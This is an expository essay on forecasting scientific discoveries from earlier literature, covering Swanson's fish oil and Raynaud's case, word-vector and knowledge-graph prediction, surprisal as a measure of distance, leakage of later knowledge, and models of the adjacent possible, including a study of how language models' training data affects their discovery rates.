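Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published the classic example of predicting a discovery from earlier papers in 1986. People with Raynaud's syndrome have attacks, usually in the cold, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up. One set of medical papers had linked the syndrome to thick blood, platelets that clump together and vessels that constrict too easily. A separate set described how fish oil counteracts these problems. Nobody had connected the two sets until Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. He called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge".

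In general, one set of papers links A to B, another links B to C, and nobody has linked A to C. Erdős Problem 281 was a similar case, since two published theorems together settled it.

The survey *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (2025) describes two ways programs can look for such links. In closed discovery, a person supplies both A and C, and the program looks for the Bs that join them. In open discovery, the person supplies only one of A and C, and the program looks for the other.

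Closed discovery makes Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's look easier to find than it was, because it starts with both topics already chosen, and thinking of fish oil was the discovery. *Make Literature-Based Discovery Great Again through Reproducible Pipelines* (2025) repeats the search using only article titles. The Raynaud's titles contain 4,554 different terms and the fish oil titles 1,059, but the two sets share only 27. These include "blood viscosity", "platelet aggregation" and "vascular reactivity", the three that Swanson had used. Anyone who had already thought of fish oil could read through the 27 terms in a few minutes.

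Open discovery is the proper test, and fish oil does much worse in it. Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2014), in *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery*, started from Raynaud's syndrome alone and used only records from before 1986 in MEDLINE, a database of medical papers. They found 1,852 concepts that appeared with the syndrome. They then ranked substances by how many of these concepts each shared with the syndrome, and fish oil came 141st.

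To improve on this, they trained a classifier to discard irrelevant linking concepts, using examples from research on Alzheimer's disease. They also kept only concepts that described bodily functions and findings, and required each to appear in the same sentence as the candidate, together with a word such as "increase". Fish oil rose to 45th. Carbon came first and nitrogen third, neither of which would have interested a doctor. "Fatty acids" came second, which would have been a useful hint because fish oil's active ingredients are fatty acids.

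Some published ranks are better because the search used part of the answer. When another team followed only the links Swanson had picked out, fish oil ranked 7th through platelet aggregation and 20th through blood viscosity, but did not appear through vascular reactivity. A researcher in 1985 would not have known which of the 1,852 concepts to follow.

Swanson's second well-known proposal, that magnesium might help with migraine, came first in Cheng and colleagues' ranking. After filtering, 86 per cent of the linking concepts for migraine led to magnesium, compared with 30 per cent of those for Raynaud's that led to fish oil. Magnesium's share may be higher partly because so many medical papers mention it, which connects it to almost everything.

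Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, describes the main difficulty as choosing among the many indirect links. Most concepts connect to at least one very common concept, and through it to nearly all the others. In his network of 112,805 diseases, genes, drugs and other objects, fish oil ranked 1,025th for Raynaud's when he counted shared connections, and 1,512th when he gave more weight to specific ones. The top of the first list included "blood", "females" and "males". However, his records ran to 2003, so these ranks do not show how close the literature of 1986 was to the discovery.

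### Whether fish oil works

Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah tested Swanson's idea in a trial with 32 patients, published as *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). Patients took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and the researchers then cooled the patients' hands to provoke an attack. Among patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, cooling no longer brought on an attack in 5 of 11 who took fish oil and 1 of 9 who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease did not benefit.

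Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, took an early report of the trial as support for his method. The trial did not prove him right, although later papers on text mining often say it did. The report gives a p-value of 0.05 for the comparison of 5 in 11 with 1 in 9, but Fisher's exact test on those numbers gives about 0.16, so a difference this large could easily be due to chance.

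There has been little research since to settle the matter. Wren searched for papers that mentioned both Raynaud's and fish oil and found five. Three were about text mining, one was the 1989 trial, and the last found no significant effect in patients with a related blood disorder. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009) pooled the results of 20 trials of alternative treatments for Raynaud's, including three of essential fatty acids, and found no significant benefit from the nutritional supplements. Most of the trials were of poor quality, so the pooled result does not show that fish oil is useless. *Cold responses and hormonal echoes*, a recent review of the condition, still cites the 1989 trial for the possible benefits of omega-3 fatty acids.

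The standard test case for predicting discoveries is therefore a link that may not be true. A program that ranks fish oil first has reproduced Swanson's hypothesis, which is much less than discovering a treatment.

### Word vectors and thermoelectric materials

Swanson's method counts shared terms. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues in Berkeley (2019) showed that a program could find new links without anyone specifying the terms. They trained a small neural network called Word2vec on 3.3 million abstracts. For each word, the network learns a vector of 200 numbers by trying to predict the words that appear near it. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

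The group looked for thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity. They ranked compounds that had never appeared in an abstract with "thermoelectric" or related words by how similar their vectors were to the vector for "thermoelectric". One compound, CsAgGa2Se4, ranked highly because it tended to appear near words like "chalcogenide", "band gap" and "optoelectronic", which also tend to appear near "thermoelectric". This method follows Swanson's reasoning but uses many weak links instead of three strong ones.

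To test the ranking, they made 18 sets of abstracts with cutoffs from 2001 to 2018 and trained separate vectors on each. They then checked whether later abstracts described the top 50 candidates from each set as thermoelectrics. Within five years, researchers were on average eight times as likely to have studied a compound from the top 50 as a random unstudied one. The advantage was threefold against compounds that calculations showed to have a band gap, which is a fairer comparison because most good thermoelectrics need one.

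The top five from before 2009 included CuGaTe2, one of the best thermoelectrics known in 2019, which researchers first reported as a thermoelectric in 2012. Two others received favourable reports eight or nine years after they would first have entered the top five. Nobody had studied the remaining two by 2019, perhaps because they contain toxic or expensive elements. They count as failures in the test, although they might work well.

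A compound also counted as a success once an abstract mentioned it with a thermoelectric keyword, regardless of how well it performed. Tshitoyan and colleagues compared their ranking with laboratory measurements for 83 materials and found a rank correlation of 0.59 with one measure of performance. But they used vectors trained on abstracts up to 2018, some of which may have reported how well the materials performed.

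### Networks of concepts

Other researchers have used networks of concepts, in which two concepts are linked once a paper has studied them together, to predict which links will form next. Mario Krenn and colleagues set up a competition to do this for concepts from AI research. In *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (2022), they report that the best methods could predict strong new links, those formed three or more times, with an AUC above 0.99. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen pair that later became linked above a randomly chosen pair that did not. In *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (2024), Gu and Krenn predicted which new pairs would have a high impact, with an AUC of 0.948 on data from 2019.

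Even with an AUC of 0.99, an average of 1 per cent of the pairs that never became linked rank above a pair that did. If there are a million unlinked pairs, about 10,000 of them rank above a typical discovery. Requiring three or more papers also limits the result to the more popular links, which are presumably the easiest to predict.

Feng Shi and James Evans treat a whole paper as a combination of either its topics or the journals it cites. In *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise* (2019), their model predicts a combination from how well its parts fit together, judging by earlier papers, and how often researchers already use each part. For new combinations of cited sources, it reached an AUC of 0.99 in biomedicine, 0.88 in physics and 0.83 for inventions. Unlike Uzzi and colleagues' measure of rare journal pairs, this model can estimate how likely a combination was before anyone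 published it.

### Turning a rank into a distance

It is hard to compare the 45th place in one study with the 1,025th in another, because the lists differ in length. *Surprisal*, which Shi and Evans use to measure how unexpected a combination is, can put such results on one scale. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to an event beforehand:

surprisal = −log₂ *p*

With base-2 logarithms, the distance is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. A discovery to which a model assigned a probability of 1 in 8 was 3 bits away, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 was about 10 bits away.

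Many programs give only a rank, so we need a rule for turning ranks into probabilities. Suppose a discovery ranks *r*th among *N* candidates. Picking it out of all *N* takes log₂ *N* bits, and picking it out of the top *r* takes log₂ *r* bits, so the ranking supplied the difference, log₂(*N*/*r*) bits.

| | 1st among 100 | 5,000th among 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance without the ranking, log₂ *N* | 6.6 bits | 19.9 bits |
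| Supplied by the ranking, log₂(*N*/*r*) | 6.6 bits | 7.6 bits |
| Remaining distance, log₂ *r* | 0 bits | 12.3 bits |

The literature was much further from the discovery in the second column than from the other, because there were still 5,000 candidates to check, even though the ranking supplied slightly more information. Percentiles would be misleading here, since that discovery is in the top 0.5 per cent of its list and the other is in the top 1 per cent.

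The remaining distance is a minimum, because nobody working beforehand would have known to stop at the 5,000th candidate. One way to allow for this is to give each candidate a probability proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is its place on the list, so that the second is half as likely as the first. The two discoveries are then 2.4 and 16.1 bits away.

By the simpler rule, fish oil was 7.1 bits away when ranked 141st and 5.5 bits away when ranked 45th. CuGaTe2, in the top five, was at most 2.3 bits away. These figures depend heavily on how the researchers drew up their lists. Cheng and colleagues ranked only elements, vitamins, fats and similar substances, so they had already restricted the answer to something in the diet. If someone who knows the answer cuts a million candidates to a sensible-looking 100, that person has supplied 13.3 bits before the program starts, and first place among the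 100 is very weak evidence that the literature was close.

Surprisal can also be converted into an expected wait. If *p* is the probability that someone publishes the link in a given year, and it stays the same, the expected wait is 1/*p* years, or 2 to the power of the surprisal in bits. A link with a surprisal of 3 bits would take eight years on average, and one with a surprisal of 10 bits about a thousand. The conversion requires accurate probabilities, and a model can rank links very well while giving probabilities that are all ten times too high.

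### Predicting what people will study

A link appears in print only if somebody decides to look for it. A model that predicts publications therefore has to predict what researchers will study as well as which links are true. A link it ranks highly may be one that people were about to study, whether or not it was true.

In models like Shi and Evans's, a discovery can appear closer just because one of its topics has become more popular. In the version in *The Innovation Recognition Paradox* (2026), the number of papers with a given combination follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number this year is 0.01, the chance of at least one paper is about 1 per cent, and the surprisal is 6.7 bits. If one of the topics becomes twice as popular, the expected number rises to 0.02 and the surprisal falls to 5.7 bits, even though the two ideas fit together no better than before.

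High surprisal, like a rare pair of journals, doesn't show how large the content gap was. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) notes that people may have tried a combination and failed, which would suggest a large gap, or may never have thought of it, in which case the gap could be tiny.

Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, designed a model to follow researchers. Their network links each paper to its authors and to the materials and properties it mentions. A simulated walker starts at a property such as ferroelectricity and picks a random paper that mentions it. It then moves to one of that paper's authors or materials, then to another paper linked to that author or material, and so on. Sourati and Evans removed the authors' names from each walk and trained Word2vec on what was left, as if each walk were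 a sentence. A material ranks highly if it often appears near the property in these walks.

This model discards nearly all the text of the abstracts and adds only the authors. Yet with a cutoff of 2001 and a pool of about 100,000 compounds, its top 50 predictions for three energy-related properties were on average twice as accurate as those of a replica of Tshitoyan and colleagues' method. The model still did substantially better than word vectors when its walkers avoided authors, so knowing who works with whom doesn't explain all of the gain. Sourati and Evans suspect that vague words in the abstracts make the text-based method less accurate.

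Sourati and Evans got their most striking result with COVID-19, when they used papers from before 2020 to rank about 4,000 existing drugs as possible treatments. Within a year, 38 per cent of their model's predictions had entered clinical trials, compared with 10 per cent for the text-based method. But drugs enter trials because researchers think they are worth testing, and these percentages don't measure whether the drugs helped patients. Sourati and Evans say their models succeed "by predicting human predictions". One predicted drug, the hormone progesterone, went into two trials partly because fewer women than men were dying of the disease.

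Forecasting what researchers will try is useful for estimating the expected wait, but it can be a very poor measure of the content gap. Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's needed only a small step, but the two literatures had so little contact that nobody was likely to take it. A random walk through shared authors would rarely get from one to the other. A good forecaster of human behaviour should therefore have ranked fish oil low in 1985, even though the argument for it was already in print.

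In *Complementary artificial intelligence designed to augment human discovery* (2022), Sourati and Evans try to separate the two questions by giving each candidate one score for how scientifically plausible it is and another for how likely researchers are to think of it. A setting, β, from −1 to 1 controls how the scores combine. Negative values favour candidates that people will soon think of, and positive values favour those they probably won't.

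*Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences* (2021), an earlier version of the work, reports that the thermoelectrics people discovered after 2001 were mostly close to "thermoelectricity" in the network. Many candidates further away also had high power factors, a component of thermoelectric performance, except when β was very high. If so, researchers could have found some good materials but were unlikely to think of them. However, these power factors were calculated, and in Tshitoyan and colleagues' data calculated values had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with measured ones.

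### A candidate is not a solution

Even a correctly predicted link can leave most of the work undone. Linking fish oil to Raynaud's does not establish how much to take or which patients it might help, and someone had to make CuGaTe2 and measure it before anyone knew it was a good thermoelectric. In mathematics, identifying the right tools may be easier than solving the problem with them, as it was for Jacob Tsimerman when he tried number fields on the unit distance problem.

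A model that proposes many candidates will also propose many false ones. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, work out the ratio. Call a statement a frontier candidate if the training data make it plausible without settling whether it is true. If the frontier candidates that a model proposes are true with average probability γ, then

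expected discoveries per false candidate = γ / (1 − γ).

When γ is one half, the model makes one discovery for each false candidate. When γ is 1 per cent, it makes one for every 99 false candidates. A developer can improve the ratio by keeping only nearly certain candidates, but those differ least from what people already know.

The team tested language models on two tasks, proposing chemical formulas for materials with given properties and proposing changes to DNA that would have a given effect. They counted only exact matches with results dated after the models' training cutoffs. Models made more discoveries when a larger share of the facts in their training data appeared only once. The theory behind this comes from an old idea in statistics. If many of the species in a sample of butterflies appear only once, there are probably many more species not yet caught. Similarly, a well-calibrated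 model should assign more probability to facts it has not seen when many of the facts in its training data appear only once.

A match with a later discovery means little unless we know how many candidates the model produced. One match among 10 candidates is good evidence that the earlier literature contained most of the answer, but if the model produced 10,000, someone would still have had to rule out up to 9,999 others.

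### Keeping later knowledge out

*Leakage* occurs when later knowledge gets into a test that is meant to use only earlier text. This could happen with fish oil and Raynaud's. Three of the five papers that Wren found on both were about text mining and used the pair as an example. A program that learned its word vectors from modern text could place the two close together because Swanson's discovery is famous, and would then seem to have predicted it.

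Leakage can also come from the vocabulary, even if every paper in the test predates the discovery. The word "gene" dates from 1909, so a test of how close the botany of 1890 was to Mendelian genetics reveals part of the solution if its list of concepts includes genes. A modern list may also merge terms that earlier authors did not know were related, which creates links that no reader of the time could have seen. Lists of words to ignore raise a similar problem. Swanson's software, Arrowsmith, skips about 9,500 words that its developers considered uninformative, and critics have said the developers tuned this list to the fish oil case.

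Researchers can also let in hindsight when they choose a method's settings. The accuracy of Sourati and Evans's method depends on how many walks it takes through the network. Too few give an incomplete picture, but too many can make the predictions worse, and researchers usually learn the best number only by checking the predictions against later discoveries. Wu, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Historical Anchors for Scientific Forecasting on Human-Aware Knowledge Graphs*, found a way to choose the number beforehand. They rank the candidates twice, once by closeness to the word "thermoelectricity" and once by closeness to materials already known to be thermoelectric, and stop adding walks when the tops of the two lists no longer grow more alike. On the thermoelectric and COVID-19 tests, the resulting predictions were on average 1.86 percentage points worse than those from the best number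 chosen with hindsight.

The main remedy for leakage is to train the model only on text published before the cutoff. Tshitoyan and colleagues did this by training new vectors for each of their 18 cutoffs. But an earlier cutoff leaves less text to learn from, and their predictions were less successful for earlier years. A discovery may therefore look further away in 2001 than in 2015 partly because the model had fewer abstracts to learn from, even if a human expert would have found it equally obvious in both years.

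Modern language models are especially risky for older periods because words have changed their meanings. A "computer" in an eighteenth-century title, for example, was a person. Koschnick (2026), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, used a model trained on historical text to study about 300,000 English book titles and patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. He measured how innovative each was by comparing it with the past and future of its field. The comparison deliberately uses later text, so it measures influence and is not a forecast, but the model should at least represent words in their historical sense. He also had a language model rewrite all the titles in a simpler style and got much the same results. This is a good check on changes in style, though a modern model could reintroduce modern meanings as it rewrites.

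Restricting a method to papers published before a discovery does not stop the person who designs the test from using hindsight. Besides thermoelectrics, Tshitoyan and colleagues tested their method on photovoltaics, ferroelectrics and topological insulators, all of which people in 2019 knew were worth studying. Physicists began to use the term "topological insulator" only around 2007. Someone forecasting from the literature of 2001 would have had to think of looking for such materials before they could rank candidates.

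## Models of the adjacent possible

Link prediction ranks a fixed list of candidates, but discoveries also create new candidates. For example, nobody could have tried to improve the steam engine before there was one. The *adjacent possible* is the set of new things that are one step away from what already exists. Several mathematical models describe how this set grows, but they are better at describing how often new things appear than how near any particular one was.

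### A box of molecules

Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, introduced the idea of the adjacent possible in the 1990s. In *Molecular autonomous agents* (2003) he explains it with a box that holds 1,000 kinds of organic molecule, which can react with each other. The adjacent possible is every kind of molecule not already in the box that a single reaction could produce. Once one of these new molecules exists, it can react too, which brings other molecules that were two reactions away within one.

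Kauffman thinks life has been expanding in this way for billions of years, from a few hundred kinds of organic molecule to trillions. There has not been enough time to make every possible molecule. About 10²⁶⁰ different proteins of 200 amino acids are possible, and he estimates that all the particles in the universe could have made at most 10¹⁹³ of them since the Big Bang, even if they had done nothing else. What exists now therefore depends heavily on what happened to exist earlier.

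A chemical reaction is clearly a step, but it is harder to say what counts as one in technology or science. In *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019) write that the Space Shuttle was already in the adjacent possible when Robert Goddard was trying to invent rocketry in the early twentieth century. That is a very long step, since the Shuttle also needed computers and decades of work on rockets. What is adjacent also depends on whose knowledge we start from. *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024), which applies the idea to economics, defines a separate adjacent possible for each person.

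A solution can be one step away from the existing literature and still be very hard to find, because the adjacent possible can be enormous even under a strict definition. Suppose a step means combining two published papers. The offline library that Adamczewski and Bloom gave their models holds about 476,000 papers, which form 113 billion pairs. If every pair were equally promising, picking out the right one would take 36.7 bits of information.

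### An urn that gains new colours

Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, modelled the adjacent possible with an urn of coloured balls. Each colour stands for something a person might come across, such as a word, a song or an idea. The colours in the urn that have not yet come up are the adjacent possible. Each turn has up to three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random and write down its colour.
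2. Put it back with ρ more balls of the same colour.
3. If the colour has never come up before, also add ν + 1 balls, each in a colour that has never been in the urn.

Suppose that ρ is 2 and ν is 1, and that the urn starts with one red ball and one blue. The first four draws might go like this:

| Draw | Colour | Urn afterwards | Chance that the next colour is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red (new) | 3 red, 1 blue, 1 green, 1 yellow | 3 in 6 |
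| 2 | Red | 5 red, 1 blue, 1 green, 1 yellow | 3 in 8 |
| 3 | Green (new) | 5 red, 3 green, 1 blue, 1 yellow, 1 orange, 1 purple | 4 in 12 |
| 4 | Red | 7 red, 3 green, 1 blue, 1 yellow, 1 orange, 1 purple | 4 in 14 |

Orange could not have come up in the first three draws, because it entered the urn only when green came out. Tria and colleagues compare such cases to sharing videos online, which was impossible when connections carried 14.4 kilobits per second.

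The number of different colours drawn follows a simple rule in the long run. Call it *D* after *t* draws. Each new colour uses up one undrawn ball and adds ν + 1, so there are about ν*D* undrawn colours in the urn. If ν is less than ρ, nearly all the other balls are copies, and the urn holds about ρ*t* balls in total. Therefore

chance that the next colour is new ≈ ν*D* / (ρ*t*).

If *t* increases by 1 per cent, there are 0.01*t* more draws, and *D* increases by 0.01*t* × ν*D* / (ρ*t*), or ν/ρ per cent. Only a power of *t* grows like this, so *D* is proportional to *t*^(ν/ρ). In the example, *D* grows as the square root of *t*, so doubling the number of colours takes four times as many draws. If ν is greater than ρ, new colours are added fast enough that copies do not crowd them out, and *D* grows in direct proportion to *t*.

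The result depends on new colours bringing in further ones. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) compares the model with an earlier urn by Hoppe, in which new colours appear but do not lead to others. In Hoppe's urn, *D* grows only as the logarithm of *t*, much more slowly than in most real data.

Tria and colleagues tested the model on records of what people wrote, played and edited. In each record the number of different items grew roughly as a power of the record's length:

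| Record | What counts as new | Exponent | Growth in different items when the record is ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Gutenberg books | A word's first appearance in the text | 0.45 | 2.8 times |
| Last.fm, artists | An artist the listener has not played before | 0.56 | 3.6 times |
| Last.fm, songs | A song the listener has not played before | 0.68 | 4.8 times |
| Wikipedia | A contributor's first edit to a page | 0.77 | 5.9 times |
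| del.icio.us, a bookmarking site | A tag new to the site or to the user | 0.78 | 6.0 times |

Matching these exponents is a weak test, because a suitable choice of ν/ρ gives any exponent between 0 and 1. The same ratio also predicts that the *R*th most common item appears with a frequency proportional to *R*^(−ρ/ν), which is a stronger test. This prediction fitted the rarer items well but not the common ones. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws are determined by the expansion* (2018) extends the explanation to Taylor's law, which relates the variability of such counts to their average.

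The records also showed that related items cluster. On Last.fm, for example, songs by the same writer tended to appear close together, but this tendency was much weaker after the researchers shuffled the order. The simple urn does not produce such clusters, so Tria and colleagues made a second version that does, in which balls related to the last draw are more likely to come up next.

However, many of these novelties were new only to one person, as when someone plays a fifty-year-old song for the first time. Tria and colleagues also point out that their data show only what people did, not the possibilities that each novelty opened up, and that the urn does not model how people combine old things into new ones.

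Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, provide evidence closer to problem-solving. They tracked record-breaking solutions in nine areas, from materials discovery to Formula 1 racing, using more than 6.8 million solutions to 6,700 tasks. As the urn model would suggest, the number of records grew faster than logarithmically but slower than linearly. But the waits between records were very uneven, and records tended to come in bursts. Yin and Wang report that existing models do not capture these patterns. If open problems behave the same way, the chance of a solution varies from year to year, and the expected wait is shorter just after an advance than after a long period without one.

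### Explosive growth from combinations

The urn does not explain where the new colours come from. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman assume that new things come from combining or modifying old ones. They start from the *TAP equation*, named after the theory of the adjacent possible, which Roger Koppl, Kauffman and others proposed in 2018:

*M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ + Σ αᵢ C(*M*ₜ, *i*), summed over *i* from 1 to *M*ₜ

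where

- *M*ₜ is the number of different things that exist at time *t*,
- C(*M*ₜ, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* of them, and
- αᵢ is the fraction of those choices that produce something new in one time step, which gets smaller as *i* grows because large combinations are harder to find and test.

In their main example, αᵢ is 0.01 to the power *i*. Ten things then produce about 0.1 new things per step. Nearly all of these are modifications of a single thing, because the 45 possible pairs contribute only 0.0045. But the number of combinations rises so quickly that 100 things produce 1.7 new ones per step and 1,000 things produce almost 21,000.

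Steel and colleagues also analysed a random version, in which each combination has a small chance of producing something at any moment. If nothing disappears, the number of things is certain to become infinite in a finite time. Starting from ten things, this takes 242 time units on average, with a standard deviation of 12. By their formula, the number takes about 195 of those units to reach 100 and the remaining 47 to become infinite.

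No real collection can become infinite, so the model must fail at some point. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) describes versions in which ageing sometimes prevents the explosion. *The TAP equation* (2022) studies a version that removes a fixed fraction of the existing things at each step. When Steel and colleagues removed 1 per cent per step in their simulations, seven of ten runs still exploded and the other three died out.

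The evidence for the equation is thin. Steel and colleagues note that the variety of human tools rose from perhaps a dozen to several hundred over more than two million years, and has since reached billions. World economic output over the past two millennia also stayed nearly flat for a long time and then rose steeply. But Steel and colleagues did not fit the equation to either record, and many other processes produce the same pattern. They acknowledge that outside changes such as mass production could also explain the economic data.

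The equation also assumes that people test the same fraction of combinations however many there are, which seems doubtful for research. If a field grows from 1,000 published results to 2,000, the number of pairs rises from about 500,000 to 2 million. If researchers then test twice as many pairs a year, they are half as likely to test any particular pair in a given year. The field can therefore make more discoveries every year even though each one takes longer to find.

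### The Good–Turing estimate

A sample can also show how much remains unseen, even without a model of where new things come from. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method that he credited to Alan Turing:

chance that the next item is new ≈ *n*₁ / *N*

where *N* is the number of items in the sample and *n*₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. If a collector has caught 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species, there is about a 20 per cent chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species.

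To see why, suppose the 100 butterflies came in random order, so that each was equally likely to be the last. The last butterfly added a new species only if it was the only one of its species in the sample, which is true of 20 of the 100.

The protein structures that Hill and Stein studied can be used to check the method. If each of the 2.9 per cent of proteins with more than one independent discoverer had exactly two, then 1,000 proteins would account for 971 single discoveries and 58 shared ones, or 1,029 discoveries. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that another independent discovery would be of a new protein is then 971 / 1,029, or 94 per cent. That leaves a 6 per cent chance of repeating an earlier discovery, the same as in the Poisson model, but the Good–Turing estimate does not assume that every protein attracts equal interest.

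This calculation does not suit most scientific literature, because researchers try not to repeat published results. Nearly every theorem has only one discoverer on record, so the formula would estimate a nearly 100 per cent chance of novelty even in an exhausted field.

The method also requires that seeing something once does not make it more likely to come up again. The urn does not meet this requirement, because after green is first drawn there are three green balls instead of one. In the example with ρ = 2 and ν = 1, in the long run only about a quarter of the colours drawn have come up just once, so the Good–Turing estimate is half the true chance of a new colour. The estimate could be too low for similar reasons in a field where each success draws people to the same topic.

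### The discovery frontier

The Good–Turing estimate also underlies the finding by Uzunoglu and colleagues that language models make more discoveries when more of their training facts appear only once. They built on work by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who had used the estimate to explain why language models make false statements. Kalai and Vempala assumed that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under this assumption, a model would almost never discover anything, because false statements vastly outnumber true ones.

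Uzunoglu and colleagues drop this assumption and divide the unseen statements into two groups. The *discovery frontier* contains the frontier candidates, which are plausible but unsettled. The other group contains a vast number of arbitrary statements, nearly all false. In 1985, the statement that fish oil helps people with Raynaud's syndrome would have been on the frontier, while the same statement about a randomly chosen substance would almost certainly have been in the arbitrary group.

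They then work out limits on how often a model makes discoveries. Let

- *s* be the share of statements in the training data that appear exactly once,
- *c* be the model's calibration error, or how far its probabilities are from accurate ones,
- *a* and *b* be the lowest and highest probability that a frontier candidate is true, and
- *L* be the share of the model's probability for unseen statements that goes to arbitrary ones.

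Leaving out small corrections for the size of the sample, the limits are

*a*(1 − *L*)(*s* − *c*) ≤ chance that an output is a discovery ≤ *b*(*s* + *c*).

The ceiling exists because a well-calibrated model can assign the frontier no more probability than the Good–Turing estimate leaves for unseen facts, and at most a fraction *b* of that probability can go to true statements. The floor is lower because some of the probability goes to arbitrary statements, and as little as a fraction *a* of the rest may go to true ones.

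If *s* is 20 per cent, *c* is 5 per cent, *a* is 10 per cent, *b* is 50 per cent and *L* is 60 per cent, between 0.6 and 12.5 per cent of outputs will be discoveries. Uzunoglu and colleagues say that *a* and *b* are hard to estimate in practice.

Their experiments used two small open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it. For the materials task, they built training sets from a database as it stood in November 2024 and varied the share of materials whose combination of elements appeared only once. They then asked for materials that first appeared in the September 2025 version. With 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b gave the exact formula for 21.3 per cent of them when no training example had a unique combination, 22.5 per cent when half did, and 27.8 per cent when all did.

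The effect is fairly modest, since the model found most of these formulas even without any unique combinations. The task was also much easier than finding a material from scratch, because the models received the elements, the desired properties and the positions of the atoms in the finished crystal, though not which element was at each position. Nobody looking for an unknown material in 2024 would have had those positions. When the models didn't have them either, the success rate was 13.9 per cent with no unique combinations and 20.6 per cent with only unique ones.

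Two further experiments support the theory. The success rate still rose when the number of different combinations in the training data stayed fixed, so greater variety does not explain the result. Training the model on the same examples three or five times worsened its calibration and eliminated the benefit of unique combinations, as the formula suggests it might.

In the genomics task, the models received a 200-letter stretch of DNA and the desired changes in its activity in three types of human cell. They had to predict the exact single edit that would produce those changes. A sequence counted as unique if no other training example shared more than 150 letters with it. Both models made more discoveries as the share of unique sequences rose. But the test edits were a random sample from the same dataset as the training examples, so the task shows that the models could fill gaps in a dataset,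 which is easier than predicting what scientists will find later.

The materials test used later discoveries, but the theory does not strictly cover it, because the limits hold for unseen facts of the same kind as the training data, and 72.3 per cent of the test materials had combinations of elements that were not in that data. When Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the models on other materials from the November 2024 database, discoveries and false proposals both increased with *s*, as the theory predicts, but on the later materials discoveries increased while false proposals fell.

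### From a rate to one solution

All these models describe discoveries in aggregate. In the urn, each undrawn colour has one ball, so all are equally likely to be drawn next, and colours not yet in the urn cannot be drawn next. The real adjacent possible contains some ideas that dozens of people are about to have and others that nobody will think of for a century.

The urn model implies a waiting time for a single colour, but the estimate is not very useful. When the urn holds ρ*t* balls, each ball has a 1/(ρ*t*) chance of being drawn, which falls as the urn fills. With ρ = 2, a colour that enters after 1,000 draws has an even chance of being drawn by draw 4,000, but a 10 per cent chance of not having been drawn by draw 100,000, and the average wait is infinite. With ρ = 8, the colour doesn't reach an even chance until draw 256,000. Nobody has measured ρ for a field of research, so one could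 get almost any wait by choosing a value.

The models become more useful when combined with a measure of distance, such as surprisal. If *r* is the number of new results a field produces each year, and *q* is the probability that any given new result is the solution, then

expected wait = 1 / (*rq*) years.

If a field produces 200 new results a year (*r*) and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being the solution (*q*), finding the solution would take five years on average. Models of the adjacent possible can help to estimate *r* and how it changes. They don't give a value for *q*, and getting *q* wrong by a factor of ten would change the estimate from five years to fifty years or six months. An expected wait is a counterfactual, and *Social Physics* (2026), a manifesto for applying physics to society, still lists forecasting and counterfactuals as goals for research on innovation.

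### Can anyone list what is possible?

Kauffman doubts that anyone could write out the adjacent possible in advance. In his talk *The Adjacent Possible* (2003), he tells the story of a squirrel with loose flaps of skin between her wrists and ankles. She jumps out of a tree to escape an owl and finds that she can glide. Perhaps someone could have guessed that use for the flaps, but Kauffman thinks nobody could list every use that every part of every organism might turn out to have. He makes the same point about technology with the example of the Romans, who had machines for throwing heavy rocks but no idea of a cruise missile.

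Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) argue in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* that the possible uses of a thing have no definite number and no natural order, so no algorithm can list them. Kauffman had already argued in *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009) that we can't assign probabilities when we can't state the set of possible outcomes, since a probability is usually a share of that set. If he is right, some discoveries had no defined surprisal before they were made, because nobody could have listed them as candidates.

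Kauffman himself raised the objection that physics can already describe every possible arrangement of particles, including those that make up a squirrel in flight. He replied that such a description does not identify the things that matter for evolution, such as wings. He also admitted in 2003 that he did not know whether his claim was true, or whether it was about mathematics or about the world.

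*Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026) gives a partial answer. It treats a large-scale description as a way of sorting a system's detailed states into groups, just as "hot" and "cold" sort the many ways molecules can move. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways and ten states in 115,975. Any finite system has a finite number of groupings, so a complete list is possible in principle, though it may be far too long to use. An infinite system can have more groupings than any list can hold. But most of these groupings have no physical meaning, so Palessandro does not think this alone proves Kauffman right.

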